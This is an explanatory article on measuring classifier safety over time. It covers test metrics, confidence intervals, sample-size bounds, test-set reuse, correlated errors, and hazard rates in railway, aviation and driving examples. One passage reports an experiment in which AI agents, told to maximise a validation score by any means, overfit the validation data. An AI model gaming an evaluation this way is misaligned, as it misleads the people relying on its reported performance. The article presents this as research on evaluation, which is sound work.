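# Evaluating the Safety of Classifiers over Time, beyond Test-Set Metrics

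## What do a classifier's test metrics measure?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Classifiers may sort images from a train's camera into "obstacle" and "no obstacle", tumours into malignant and benign, or chatbot messages into safe and unsafe. Most classifiers today are made with machine learning, in which a training procedure fits the sorting rule to examples. Developers then test the classifier on further examples whose correct answers they know, and usually report its accuracy, precision, recall and specificity.

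A classifier's test metrics describe its performance on one set of examples from some past period. Safety depends on the harm that follows when people rely on the classifier for months or years while its inputs and surroundings change. Regulators have not yet settled how to estimate that harm from test metrics. On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use and to detect changes over time, according to a note by the law firm Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

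### Scores, thresholds and labels

A classifier with two classes usually computes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" when the number is above a threshold. People often call this number a confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that such systems are safe, warns that the number is not usually confidence that the algorithm is correct.

Someone has to choose the classifier's threshold, and a lower one catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the ADNEX model, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform the more extensive operation when that probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine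 unnecessary extensive operations for every necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40% because they disagreed about how bad each kind of mistake is, and more test data would not settle that disagreement. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues complain in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (2026) that many developers ignore this choice and compute their metrics at 0.5, which rarely matches a real trade-off.

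Developers split their examples into a training set, which they use to train the model, and a test set, which they hold back to estimate how the classifier will do on new cases. Each test case has a true label, the correct class, which someone must establish independently of the classifier. This can be difficult, since specialists often disagree about the same scan or tissue sample. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites an estimate that about a fifth of the images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, have several plausible labels but only one official one. Where the labels are doubtful, the metrics measure agreement with whoever assigned them.

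### The confusion matrix

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 cases, of which 500 are positive, meaning that they truly belong to the dangerous class. The prevalence, the share of positive cases, is then 5%. Suppose also that the classifier flags 90% of the positive cases and correctly passes 95% of the others. A table that counts its decisions by true class and predicted class is a confusion matrix:

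| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 hits | 475 false alarms | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 misses | 9,025 correct passes | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The usual metrics are all ratios of cells in this table.

| Metric | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct passes) / all cases | 94.75% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | hits / (hits + misses) | 90% |
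| Miss rate | misses / (hits + misses) = 1 − recall | 10% |
| Specificity | correct passes / (correct passes + false alarms) | 95% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 48.6% |

Recall is the share of real obstacles that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of obstacle-free cases that it leaves unflagged. Both are conditional on the truth. Precision is conditional on the detector's decision, since it is the share of flagged cases that contain an obstacle. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018), an essay on the statistician Frank Harrell's website, argues that people who use predictions need figures conditional on the decision, because they don't yet know the truth. In the example, a train driver who hears the alarm should put the chance of an obstacle at a little under half. When the alarm stays silent,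 the chance is 50 in 9,075, or about 0.6%. Both numbers would change with the prevalence of obstacles, even if the detector stayed the same. The essay's argument is only half right for someone judging safety, who also needs to know how many real obstacles will go unflagged. The miss rate measures this, and it is conditional on the truth.

Accuracy combines results for both classes, so it is a poor guide when dangerous cases are rare. A classifier that never flags anything misses every dangerous case, but it is right about all 9,500 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 95%, a quarter of a percentage point higher than the working classifier's. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, where they tested seven language models on predicting whether the actions of an AI agent, a program that carries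 out tasks by itself, would be risky. Because most recorded actions were harmless, models could keep a fairly high accuracy while missing a substantial share of the risky ones. Some models with lower accuracy maintained their recall better when predicting further ahead.

The problem is that accuracy weighs a miss and a false alarm equally. If each miss in the example counts as w false alarms, the working classifier has a weighted error total of 50w + 475, and the classifier that never flags has a total of 500w. At w = 1, the classifier that never flags has the lower total, 500 to 525, but the working classifier has the lower total once w exceeds about 1.06. At w = 9, the weight that the ADNEX threshold implies, the totals are 925 for the working classifier and 4,500 for the other. Ranking the useless classifier higher therefore makes sense only if missing a danger is hardly worse than raising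 a false alarm, which almost nobody believes about tumours or trains. Van Calster and colleagues show that accuracy is also an improper measure at most thresholds that matter in medicine, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can have a higher expected accuracy than one with the correct probabilities.

Some evaluations report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against one minus specificity for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The AUC depends only on how cases are ranked, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for an operation she might need.

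### The assumption behind a test score

A result on 10,000 past cases matters for what it implies about other cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the standard reasoning. Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its true label and ℓ for a penalty, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average penalty over the n test cases is the empirical error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

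In the example it is 525/10,000, or 5.25%, which is one minus the accuracy. What the developers would like to know is the expected error, the average penalty on new cases from the same source:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here (X, Y) is a random draw from a distribution that is "fixed but unknown". R̂ can serve as an estimate of R if three conditions hold. The test data must be independent of the model, so they can't be used to train it. The test cases must be drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d.). And there must be enough of them to keep the sampling uncertainty small.

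For safety over time, the most important assumption behind R(f) is that the distribution is fixed. Using R(f) as a forecast for next year assumes that next year's cases will come from the same distribution as the test cases, and the test set contains no cases from next year with which to check this. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the i.i.d. assumption can't be tested directly in any case, though they allow weaker versions. One of these, for data that arrive in sequence, is stationarity, which lets successive cases depend on one another. But it still requires the statistics of the process to stay the same throughout, so it doesn't help when they change.

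A classifier's accuracy can drop even on new data deliberately collected in the same way as its test set. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure for collecting the pictures, and found that well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on it. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which is not what would happen if years of competition had tuned models to the old test pictures. The researchers instead attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled. If accuracy falls that much despite careful imitation, it could plausibly fall further in a new hospital or a new winter.

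*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a test result should include the conditions of use, because they define the population the claim is about. Developers of automated driving already specify an operational design domain, which is the places, roads, weather and traffic in which the vehicle is to drive. Extending a result beyond that domain requires further evidence. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) applies the same idea by writing the gap between performance in use and performance on the benchmark as a sum of terms, one per assumption. The gap is roughly zero when all the assumptions hold. The sum is approximate because the size of each term can depend on the order in which one drops the assumptions. It helps rank which assumptions most need testing.

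### Error, failure, hazard and harm

Safety engineers distinguish several things that people tend to lump together as "errors". The standard vocabulary for computing systems comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Many errors never lead to a failure. Usage varies, and *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) reserves "failure" for when a component can no longer do its job at all, including when the computer it runs on breaks down.

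A hazard is a property of the whole system. John Thomas's chapter of the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind carries the gas away from people. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons". It limits hazards to those caused by malfunctioning behaviour, but *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommends dropping this restriction because people and vehicles can interact dangerously even when nothing is broken.

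If the train's detector misses a fallen tree in one image, that is an error. If it keeps missing the tree and no brake command comes, the system has failed. The hazard is the train continuing towards the tree, and the harm is the injury to passengers, which the driver may still prevent by seeing the tree in time. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a similar sequence for an underwater inspection vehicle. A misclassified object is passed to path planning, the vehicle steers erratically and comes too close to the structure it is inspecting, and a collision may follow. One proposed remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged and have the vehicle keep the maximum safe distance whenever it is uncertain.

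### What the table leaves out

The confusion matrix covers only the first step of that chain, and it counts every error equally. The 50 misses in the example count the same whether they are 50 plastic bags or 50 people. Engineers compute risk from both the probability and the severity of a harm, but the matrix doesn't include severity. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) note in *The missing link* that overlooking a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while overlooking a distant one may be harmless.

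Test metrics also don't measure the order or duration of errors, so shuffling the test cases leaves every metric unchanged. Fifty misses spread over fifty separate encounters may never matter if the classifier corrects each one on the next image, but fifty in a row, at ten images a second, mean that it misses one obstacle for five seconds. Salay and colleagues describe a car waiting to turn left whose system misses the oncoming vehicle in several successive images and so starts a turn it should not make.

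Overall recall also doesn't show the conditions in which the errors occur. Suppose 100 of the 500 positive cases occur at night, and 40 of the 50 misses are among them. Recall is then 97.5% by day and 60% by night, but the overall recall in the table is still 90%. A railway that runs mostly at night could expect recall well below that.

Finally, test metrics omit the date of the test data. ADNEX was trained on data from patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.91, a good result for those women in those years. Cabitza and colleagues object that most development of medical models treats accuracy as a stable property of the model, although clinical practice, diagnostic criteria, laboratory technology and patient populations all change.

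### What a static test does well

The test set is still needed because it lets developers measure a classifier's performance before anyone's safety depends on it. A developer can easily run ten candidate detectors over the same 10,000 images, and again after every software update, without putting anyone in front of a train. Because the images and labels stay the same, any difference in the scores comes from the detectors.

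Machine learning owes much of its progress to this arrangement. The reported error rate on the ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, while research groups competed on shared data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists long-standing complaints, including that researchers overfit the test data and that scores transfer badly to the real world. Freiesleben and Zezulka collect evidence that the second complaint holds for absolute scores but much less for rankings. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, every model scored lower but the ranking stayed the same, and it has largely held on other image collections as well. A test set is therefore better evidence that one detector beats another than that the better one misses 10% of obstacles. A ranking can help a railway choose a supplier, but the railway needs the absolute rate to say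 how many obstacles the chosen detector will miss next winter.

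## How much does one test result prove if nothing changes?

Even if nobody modifies the train's detector and next year's cases come from exactly the same distribution as the test cases, the measured miss rate of 10% is partly luck. Another 500 positive cases from the same source might have produced 43 misses, or 58. It is therefore useful to estimate how far the measured rate is likely to be from the true miss rate.

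### The interval around a miss rate

If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the number of misses K among n positive cases follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For 50 misses in 500 positive cases, the exact 95% interval for the true miss rate p, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from 7.5% to 13.0%. The detector's true recall could therefore plausibly be as low as 87%. A test of this size would produce 50 or more misses only 2.5% of the time if p were 7.5%, and 50 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if p were 13.0%. Over many tests, intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

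The 9,500 negative cases contribute nothing to this interval, because the detector can't miss an obstacle that isn't there. Three test sets of 10,000 cases, all with a measured miss rate of 10%, can therefore differ widely in what they reveal:

| Positive cases among 10,000 | Misses | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 500 | 50 | 7.5% to 13.0% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 9.2% to 10.9% |

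The false alarm rate in the running example rests on 9,500 cases, so its interval is narrow, at 4.6% to 5.5%. The miss rate rests on only the other 500 and is less precise, which a reader who hears "tested on 10,000 images" may not realize. Splitting the data into subgroups makes the estimates less precise still. The 40 misses among 100 night-time cases are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 30% to 50%.

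### When a test finds no errors

A safety engineer would prefer a detector that misses nothing in the test. But a true miss rate of p still gives a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ that n independent positive cases produce no misses. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a detector catches all 500 obstacles in a test, its miss rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Establishing a miss rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 positive cases without an error, and at a prevalence of 5% the developers would have to collect 600,000 cases to find that many. Establishing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion positive cases. At ten images a second, that is nine and a half years of continuous film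 with an obstacle in every frame. This is one reason engineers also use evidence from operation, which they can combine with earlier results through Bayesian inference.

A detector that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. Even if its true miss rate is one in 20,000, half the target rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a miss. To pass with 95% probability, it would need a true miss rate of about one in 585,000. Developers can instead plan to allow a few misses, but each one increases the number of cases needed. Allowing one miss requires about 47,000 cases to establish the same bound.

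### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder guarantee that holds for any penalty between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data. If R̂ is the average penalty over n independent cases and R the expected penalty, then

P(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this formula to a detector of runway signs for an aircraft braking system. With a tolerance ε of 0.012 and δ of 0.001, the formula requires 26,393 independent samples. The detector's target miss rate in testing is 10% per image, and the highest rate the system could tolerate is about 12.4%. The tolerance ε is half the gap between them. Halving ε would quadruple the number of samples required.

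Pai describes the figure as pessimistic, since Hoeffding's inequality has to cover every possible distribution. For a miss rate near 10%, the normal approximation to the binomial would require only about 6,800 cases. The difference is much larger for rare errors. Estimating a rate to within one in 10,000 at 95% confidence requires about 180 million cases under Hoeffding's inequality, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 after 30,000 cases without an error. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for planning a test when developers know little about the error rate than for interpreting the result.

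### Near-duplicate images

All these formulas assume independent cases, but consecutive video frames are not independent. Suppose the 500 positive images come from ten encounters with obstacles, each filmed for five seconds at ten images a second. A detector that misses a grey boulder in one frame will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, it detects each obstacle in all 50 frames or in none, so the 50 misses all come from one boulder. The test result is then one miss in ten encounters, and the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.3% to 44.5%.

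Real footage falls between this extreme and full independence. If each encounter supplies m images and the correlation between errors on two images from the same encounter is ρ, the effective number of cases is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the 500 images provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Filming the same obstacles at twenty images a second would double the size of the test set but add almost no information, whereas filming ten new obstacles would double the information.

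Pai accepts that the runway images are correlated but still assumes independence when setting the requirements, arguing that the assumption serves there only to specify what the detector must achieve. Pai says the assumption can't be used to check whether a real detector meets those requirements. Collecting 26,393 independent samples would therefore take far more than 26,393 frames.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem when they appear in both the training and test data. Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, warn in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* that randomly splitting one database can make the test data resemble the training data "too well", so that the score is too high. They recommend collecting test data at places and times that overlap as little as possible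 with those of the training data.

### Choosing a model on the test set

The formulas also assume that nobody used the test cases to pick the classifier. Suppose a developer runs ten candidate detectors on the 500 positive cases. Each has a true miss rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. The developer will choose the detector with the lowest measured miss rate and report that rate, which will be about 7.9% on average. Real detectors tend to fail on the same cases, so the bias is usually smaller.

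If the developer fixes the ten candidates in advance, Hoeffding's inequality needs only a small correction. Replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(20/δ) raises Pai's sample from 26,393 to about 34,400. If the developer instead looks at the scores and designs the next model in response, the new model depends on the test cases, even if the cases stay hidden. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies directly, and that accurately scoring k models chosen this way can require a test set that grows with √k instead of log k.

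Test sets are often reused. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites ARC Prize, a reasoning competition for AI systems, which by 2024 had produced about 10,000 scores from the same private set of 100 tasks. This kind of reuse has usually done only modest damage. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared test sets that had been reused with ones used only once in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, and found little sign of severe overfitting.

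*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much tuning on the test set inflates accuracy. It covers 36,000 models trained on five image and language tasks, with training settings chosen either on separate validation data, as textbooks advise, or on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised average accuracy by about 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the task and type of model. It almost never changed which type of model scored highest, but the bias always makes a model look better, so a miss rate measured this way will tend to be too low. The experiment tried only 30 random settings per run, and a search that learned from earlier scores could increase the bias.

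Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that the damage is modest because successful recipes are short and so can't carry much information about particular test cases. In one experiment, AI agents developed models and were told only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. With 5,000 validation cases, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin of error grew from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the last. This protection depends on how the people or agents developing the model behave. When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the score was more than 10% better than on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

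Reusing test data may be riskier for a safety evaluation than for an ordinary leaderboard, because a safety evaluation tends to report several figures, such as false alarms and miss rates by day and by night. Allouah and Duchi prove that in the worst case the number of test cases needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks. With feedback on several criteria, the model that came first on the reused data failed to come first on fresh data in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when the feedback was a single combined score. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in normal development.

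*The reusable holdout* (Google Research, 2015) proposes one defence, which is to let developers query the test set only through an algorithm that limits how much its answers depend on any single case. A simpler defence is to withhold a second test set and use it only once. Neither helps if the test cases were already in the training data, and Hardt notes that evaluators can't know what that data contains when it comes from huge crawls of the web.

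### What the ImageNet replication found

ImageNet classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on a rebuilt test set, and reuse of the old test set was the obvious possible cause. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) divides the drop into three parts: sampling error, adaptation to the old test set, and a difference between the two distributions.

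Sampling error was far too small to explain the drop in accuracy. With 10,000 new images, the 95% interval is at most one percentage point either way. Adaptation to the old test set through repeated use was also a poor explanation, because newer models lost less accuracy than older ones. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. The researchers couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. To test how much the selection of pictures mattered, they built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, differing only in how readily human annotators had agreed with the label. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between the versions.

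A later study explained most of the drop. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the old images by choosing new ones that a similar share of annotators had accepted, but they estimated that share from about ten people per image. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that noise in these estimates biased the match. The pool of candidates contained many hard images, and some were chosen because they happened to get more favorable votes than a larger group would have given them. When 40 annotators judged each image in a new round, they accepted the old images 85% of the time and the new ones 81%. Correcting for the bias left about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

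The replication is therefore weaker evidence that classifiers fail on new pictures of equal difficulty than it first seemed. It is still a warning for safety, because a difference in difficulty that a careful team did not notice changed accuracy by about eight points, while the binomial intervals around the original scores extended less than half a point either way.

### One sample at a single time

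People often object that a test is only one sample at a single time. The objection combines three limits: the test has finitely many cases, they come from one period, and they test one version of the system. Write R_t(f_v) for the expected error of version v in period t. The test estimates R₀(f₀), the error of the original version in the original period, and the gap between its result and the error that matters later is

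R_t(f_v) − R̂ = [R₀(f₀) − R̂] + [R_t(f₀) − R₀(f₀)] + [R_t(f_v) − R_t(f₀)]

The first bracket is sampling error, the second is the effect of time on an unchanged classifier, and the third is the effect of updates. Every calculation so far has set the last two to zero. Testing more cases shrinks only the first. With 10,000 positive cases and 1,000 misses, the interval for the miss rate narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%. If the miss rate rises to 15% next winter, it will still fall outside that interval, because the larger test only made the estimate more precise for the winter it sampled.

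The second limit resembles the problem with video frames, because all the cases from one year share that year's conditions. Suppose the miss rate varies between years with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developers estimate the long-run average miss rate using 500 positive cases from a single year, the standard error is about 3.3 points. Testing a hundred times as many cases from that year would only reduce it to 3.0. The developers also can't calculate this standard error from one year's data, because those data don't show how much the years differ.

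The third limit, which follows from good practice, is that a test result applies directly only to the version tested. Chen and colleagues advise developers to freeze the algorithm before anyone sees the test data, and to test the exact version that will go on the market. This prevents developers from adjusting the algorithm to improve its result. After an update, though, the old score is evidence about the new version only to the extent that someone can show the two behave alike.

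### Ruling out bad classifiers

These limits weaken a pass much more than a fail. Suppose the railway requires a miss rate of at most 5%. A detector that met this requirement would miss 50 or more of 500 independent obstacles in fewer than one in 100,000 tests, so the railway can reject this detector without knowing anything about next winter. If the test cases represent conditions in which the detector is supposed to work, failing the test is enough to refute a claim that it is safe throughout its service life.

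Rejecting a classifier also takes far fewer cases. Showing that its miss rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without an error. But if the true rate were one in 10,000, the probability of three or more misses in the first 1,000 cases would be only about one in 6,500. A railway can therefore run a small test first and avoid paying for a large one if the classifier fails.

Chen and colleagues describe how to build such a test by setting a performance goal beforehand and comparing it with the lower confidence limit instead of the score itself. A detector with a measured recall of 90% would fail a goal of 88% if its lower confidence limit were 87%. They also warn about software that discards poor-quality images before they reach the classifier, since some of those images may be the difficult ones. If the detector's camera software had discarded 25 additional images of obstacles as too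 blurred, counting them all as misses would lower its recall from 90% to 85.7%.

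## How do classification errors become hazards over time?

A test gives a miss rate per image, but a railway wants to know how often a train will run on towards an obstacle. The link between the two is the demand, one occasion on which the system needs a correct decision. A fallen tree is one demand, even if it appears in fifty images. If demands arrive at a rate of λ per hour and the system fails on a share q of them, the hazard rate is λq per hour. As long as both stay constant, the probability of at least one hazard in T hours is

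P(T) = 1 − e^(−λqT)

If a train meets an obstacle on average once every 1,000 hours and its detection system misses 1% of obstacles, a hazard occurs on average once every 100,000 hours. A train that runs 5,000 hours a year then has about a 5% chance of a hazard in that year, and a railway with 200 such trains should expect ten hazards a year.

Engineers can get λ from the railway's records. To find q, they need to know how the system combines the classifier's answers on successive images, and whether the classifier's mistakes occur singly or together.

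### A runway sign in twelve images

Pai works out q for the aircraft braking system, whose camera looks for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas of an airport, by starting from the harm a missing alert could cause. A missing alert counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking out for the signs, and aviation guidance allows one such failure in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment allocated part of that allowance, 4 failures in 10,000 flights, to missed signs. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so the target is half that, or 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

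The detector has little time. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres a second, the pilot's three-second reaction takes up 46 metres and braking another 20. The system must detect the sign within 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. It examines 12 images and confirms a sign if at least six of them show it, in any order. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has a miss rate of p and the misses are independent, then

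q = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to k = 12

At a miss rate of 0.1, q is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the target. The system just meets the target at a miss rate of about 0.124. At 0.2, q is about 3.9 in 1,000, roughly 78 times higher than at 0.1. A failure takes at least seven misses, so q grows roughly with the seventh power of the miss rate. Combining images lets a classifier with only 90% recall meet a demanding target, but it also makes the system very sensitive to changes in recall.

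Engineers can make the system tolerate more misses by requiring fewer detections. Requiring five instead of six would let it meet the target with a miss rate of up to about 0.177, while requiring seven would lower the limit to 0.087. However, requiring fewer detections causes more false alerts. If the detector wrongly saw a sign in 5% of images, independently, requiring six detections would produce a false alert in about 1 in 90,000 sets of 12 images, and requiring five would produce one in about 1 in 5,400. Pai leaves false alerts for later work and says that requirements that ignore them are too optimistic.

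### When the images fail together

The formula for q treats errors on the 12 images as independent, although the images are near-duplicates taken within little more than a second. The table shows how q changes as the errors become more correlated. The intermediate cases assume that the miss rate varies from sign to sign according to a beta distribution, a common choice.

| Miss rate per image | Correlation between misses | Failures per sign | Multiple of the target |
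|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00018 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 1 (all 12 fail together) | 0.1 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.0039 | 20 |

A correlation of just 0.01 uses up nearly all of the safety margin. The first four detectors have the same recall, so a developer who looks only at recall can't tell them apart. A few difficult signs can have the same effect. If 2 signs in 10,000 are so dirty or badly lit that the detector misses them in every image, those signs alone account for all the failures the target allows.

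Pai assumes independence only to set the requirements, and argues that this is safe because the detector's behaviour on a sequence lies somewhere between always right and always wrong, as does random failure. Pai concludes that a detector verified to meet the requirements will also meet the target. Meeting the per-image requirement alone doesn't guarantee this. A detector that always misses the same tenth of signs has a per-image miss rate of exactly 0.1, as required, but fails 500 times as often as the target allows.

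But Pai's requirements also include the original target per taxi operation, and Pai insists that developers verify all the requirements on correlated data. In practice, developers would have to test on whole encounters with signs. By the rule of three, they would need about 15,000 encounters without a failure to support the target.

### How long a miss lasts

The six-of-12 rule ignores the order of the misses, but the order matters for a vehicle that has to react continuously. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) represents misses with a two-state Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The two states are seeing the object and missing it. One parameter sets the share of time the system misses the object, and another sets how long each gap lasts on average,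 so researchers can lengthen the gaps without changing the overall miss rate.

Two detectors that each process ten images a second with a recall of 90% can differ greatly in how often they lose an object that is continuously in view. If the first detector's misses are independent, it will lose the object for a second or longer about once in 35 years. If the second detector's misses come in gaps that last one second on average, it will lose the object for that long about every 26 seconds.

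Piazzoni and colleagues fed such errors into Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator where the car followed another vehicle to a red light at average speeds of 7, 10 or 15 metres a second. At 15 metres a second, the car travels 15 metres during a one-second gap in detection without detecting the vehicle in front. They also point out that detection gets worse with distance and in poor light, so a realistic model of these errors needs different error rates for different zones around the car.

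Salay and colleagues include this step in their safety case as a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. The formula can differ between driving conditions. In their left-turn example, the errors can be failures to detect the oncoming car, or repeated small errors in its position that lead the system to misjudge its speed.

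### A car approaching a pedestrian

A confusion matrix can also be an input to a model of the whole vehicle. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) models a car on a road of 65 cells, with a stretch of sidewalk beside cell 57. The sidewalk holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. In either case, it must not stop before cell 56.

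At each time step, the classifier labels the sidewalk and the controller acts on the label as if it were correct. If the label is "pedestrian", the controller follows a plan for stopping at cell 56. If it is "object", the car slows to one cell per step, and if it is "empty", the car speeds up to its maximum. The car can change its speed by only one unit per step. For a given true content of the sidewalk, the confusion matrix gives the probability of each label, and therefore of each possible next position and speed. These probabilities define a Markov chain, which a standard program can use to calculate how likely the car is to meet each requirement.

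In one of their examples, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15, and as empty with probability 3/15. A car that starts at ten cells per step has to slow down at every step to stop in time. For the first nine steps either "pedestrian" or "object" will do, and the last label must be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping correctly is therefore

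(12/15)⁹ × (10/15) ≈ 0.0895

The same confusion matrix can lead to very different failure rates, depending on the car's speed. In this example, the car stops correctly only about 9% of the time (the paper prints this probability as 0.895, which is ten times too high). If its top speed were one cell per step, only the last label would matter, and it would stop correctly two times in three.

Developers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall over precision. Badithela and colleagues show that neither maximum recall nor maximum precision meets every requirement. In the version with a top speed of one cell per step, their way of building confusion matrices gives the following results:

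| Recall | Precision | Stops for a pedestrian | Stops needlessly for an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 2.8% |

A classifier that always output "pedestrian" would have perfect recall, but the car would stop every time. If the classifier output "pedestrian" only at very high confidence, it could have perfect precision while the car still drove past most pedestrians.

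The model assumes that the pedestrian never moves and that each label is drawn independently from the same matrix, whether the car is 50 cells away or one. Here, unlike in the runway example, independence makes the result look worse. If the classifier gave the same label throughout the approach, the fast car would stop correctly 67% of the time, because the classifier would need to be right only once. Correlated errors are dangerous when a system needs a few correct labels out of many, as the runway detector does, but they can help when it needs every label in a run to be correct. Whether independence is a cautious or an optimistic assumption therefore depends on how the system uses the labels.

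### Classifier errors in a railway's failure budget

Railway engineers express their targets as safety integrity levels (SILs). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, lists the tolerable hazard rate for each level and says that AI models, whose accuracy targets are typically 80% to 99%, do not meet these rates. The conclusion is plausible, but hazard rates and accuracy have different units. Comparing them requires the demand rate. The last column of this table assumes two demands a day.

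| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Highest tolerable failure rate per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 in 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 in a million |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 in 10 million |

A single classifier that misses 1% of obstacles fails about 80 times as often as SIL 1, the least strict safety integrity level, allows. According to the same paper, railways don't currently use AI where lives depend on detecting an obstacle.

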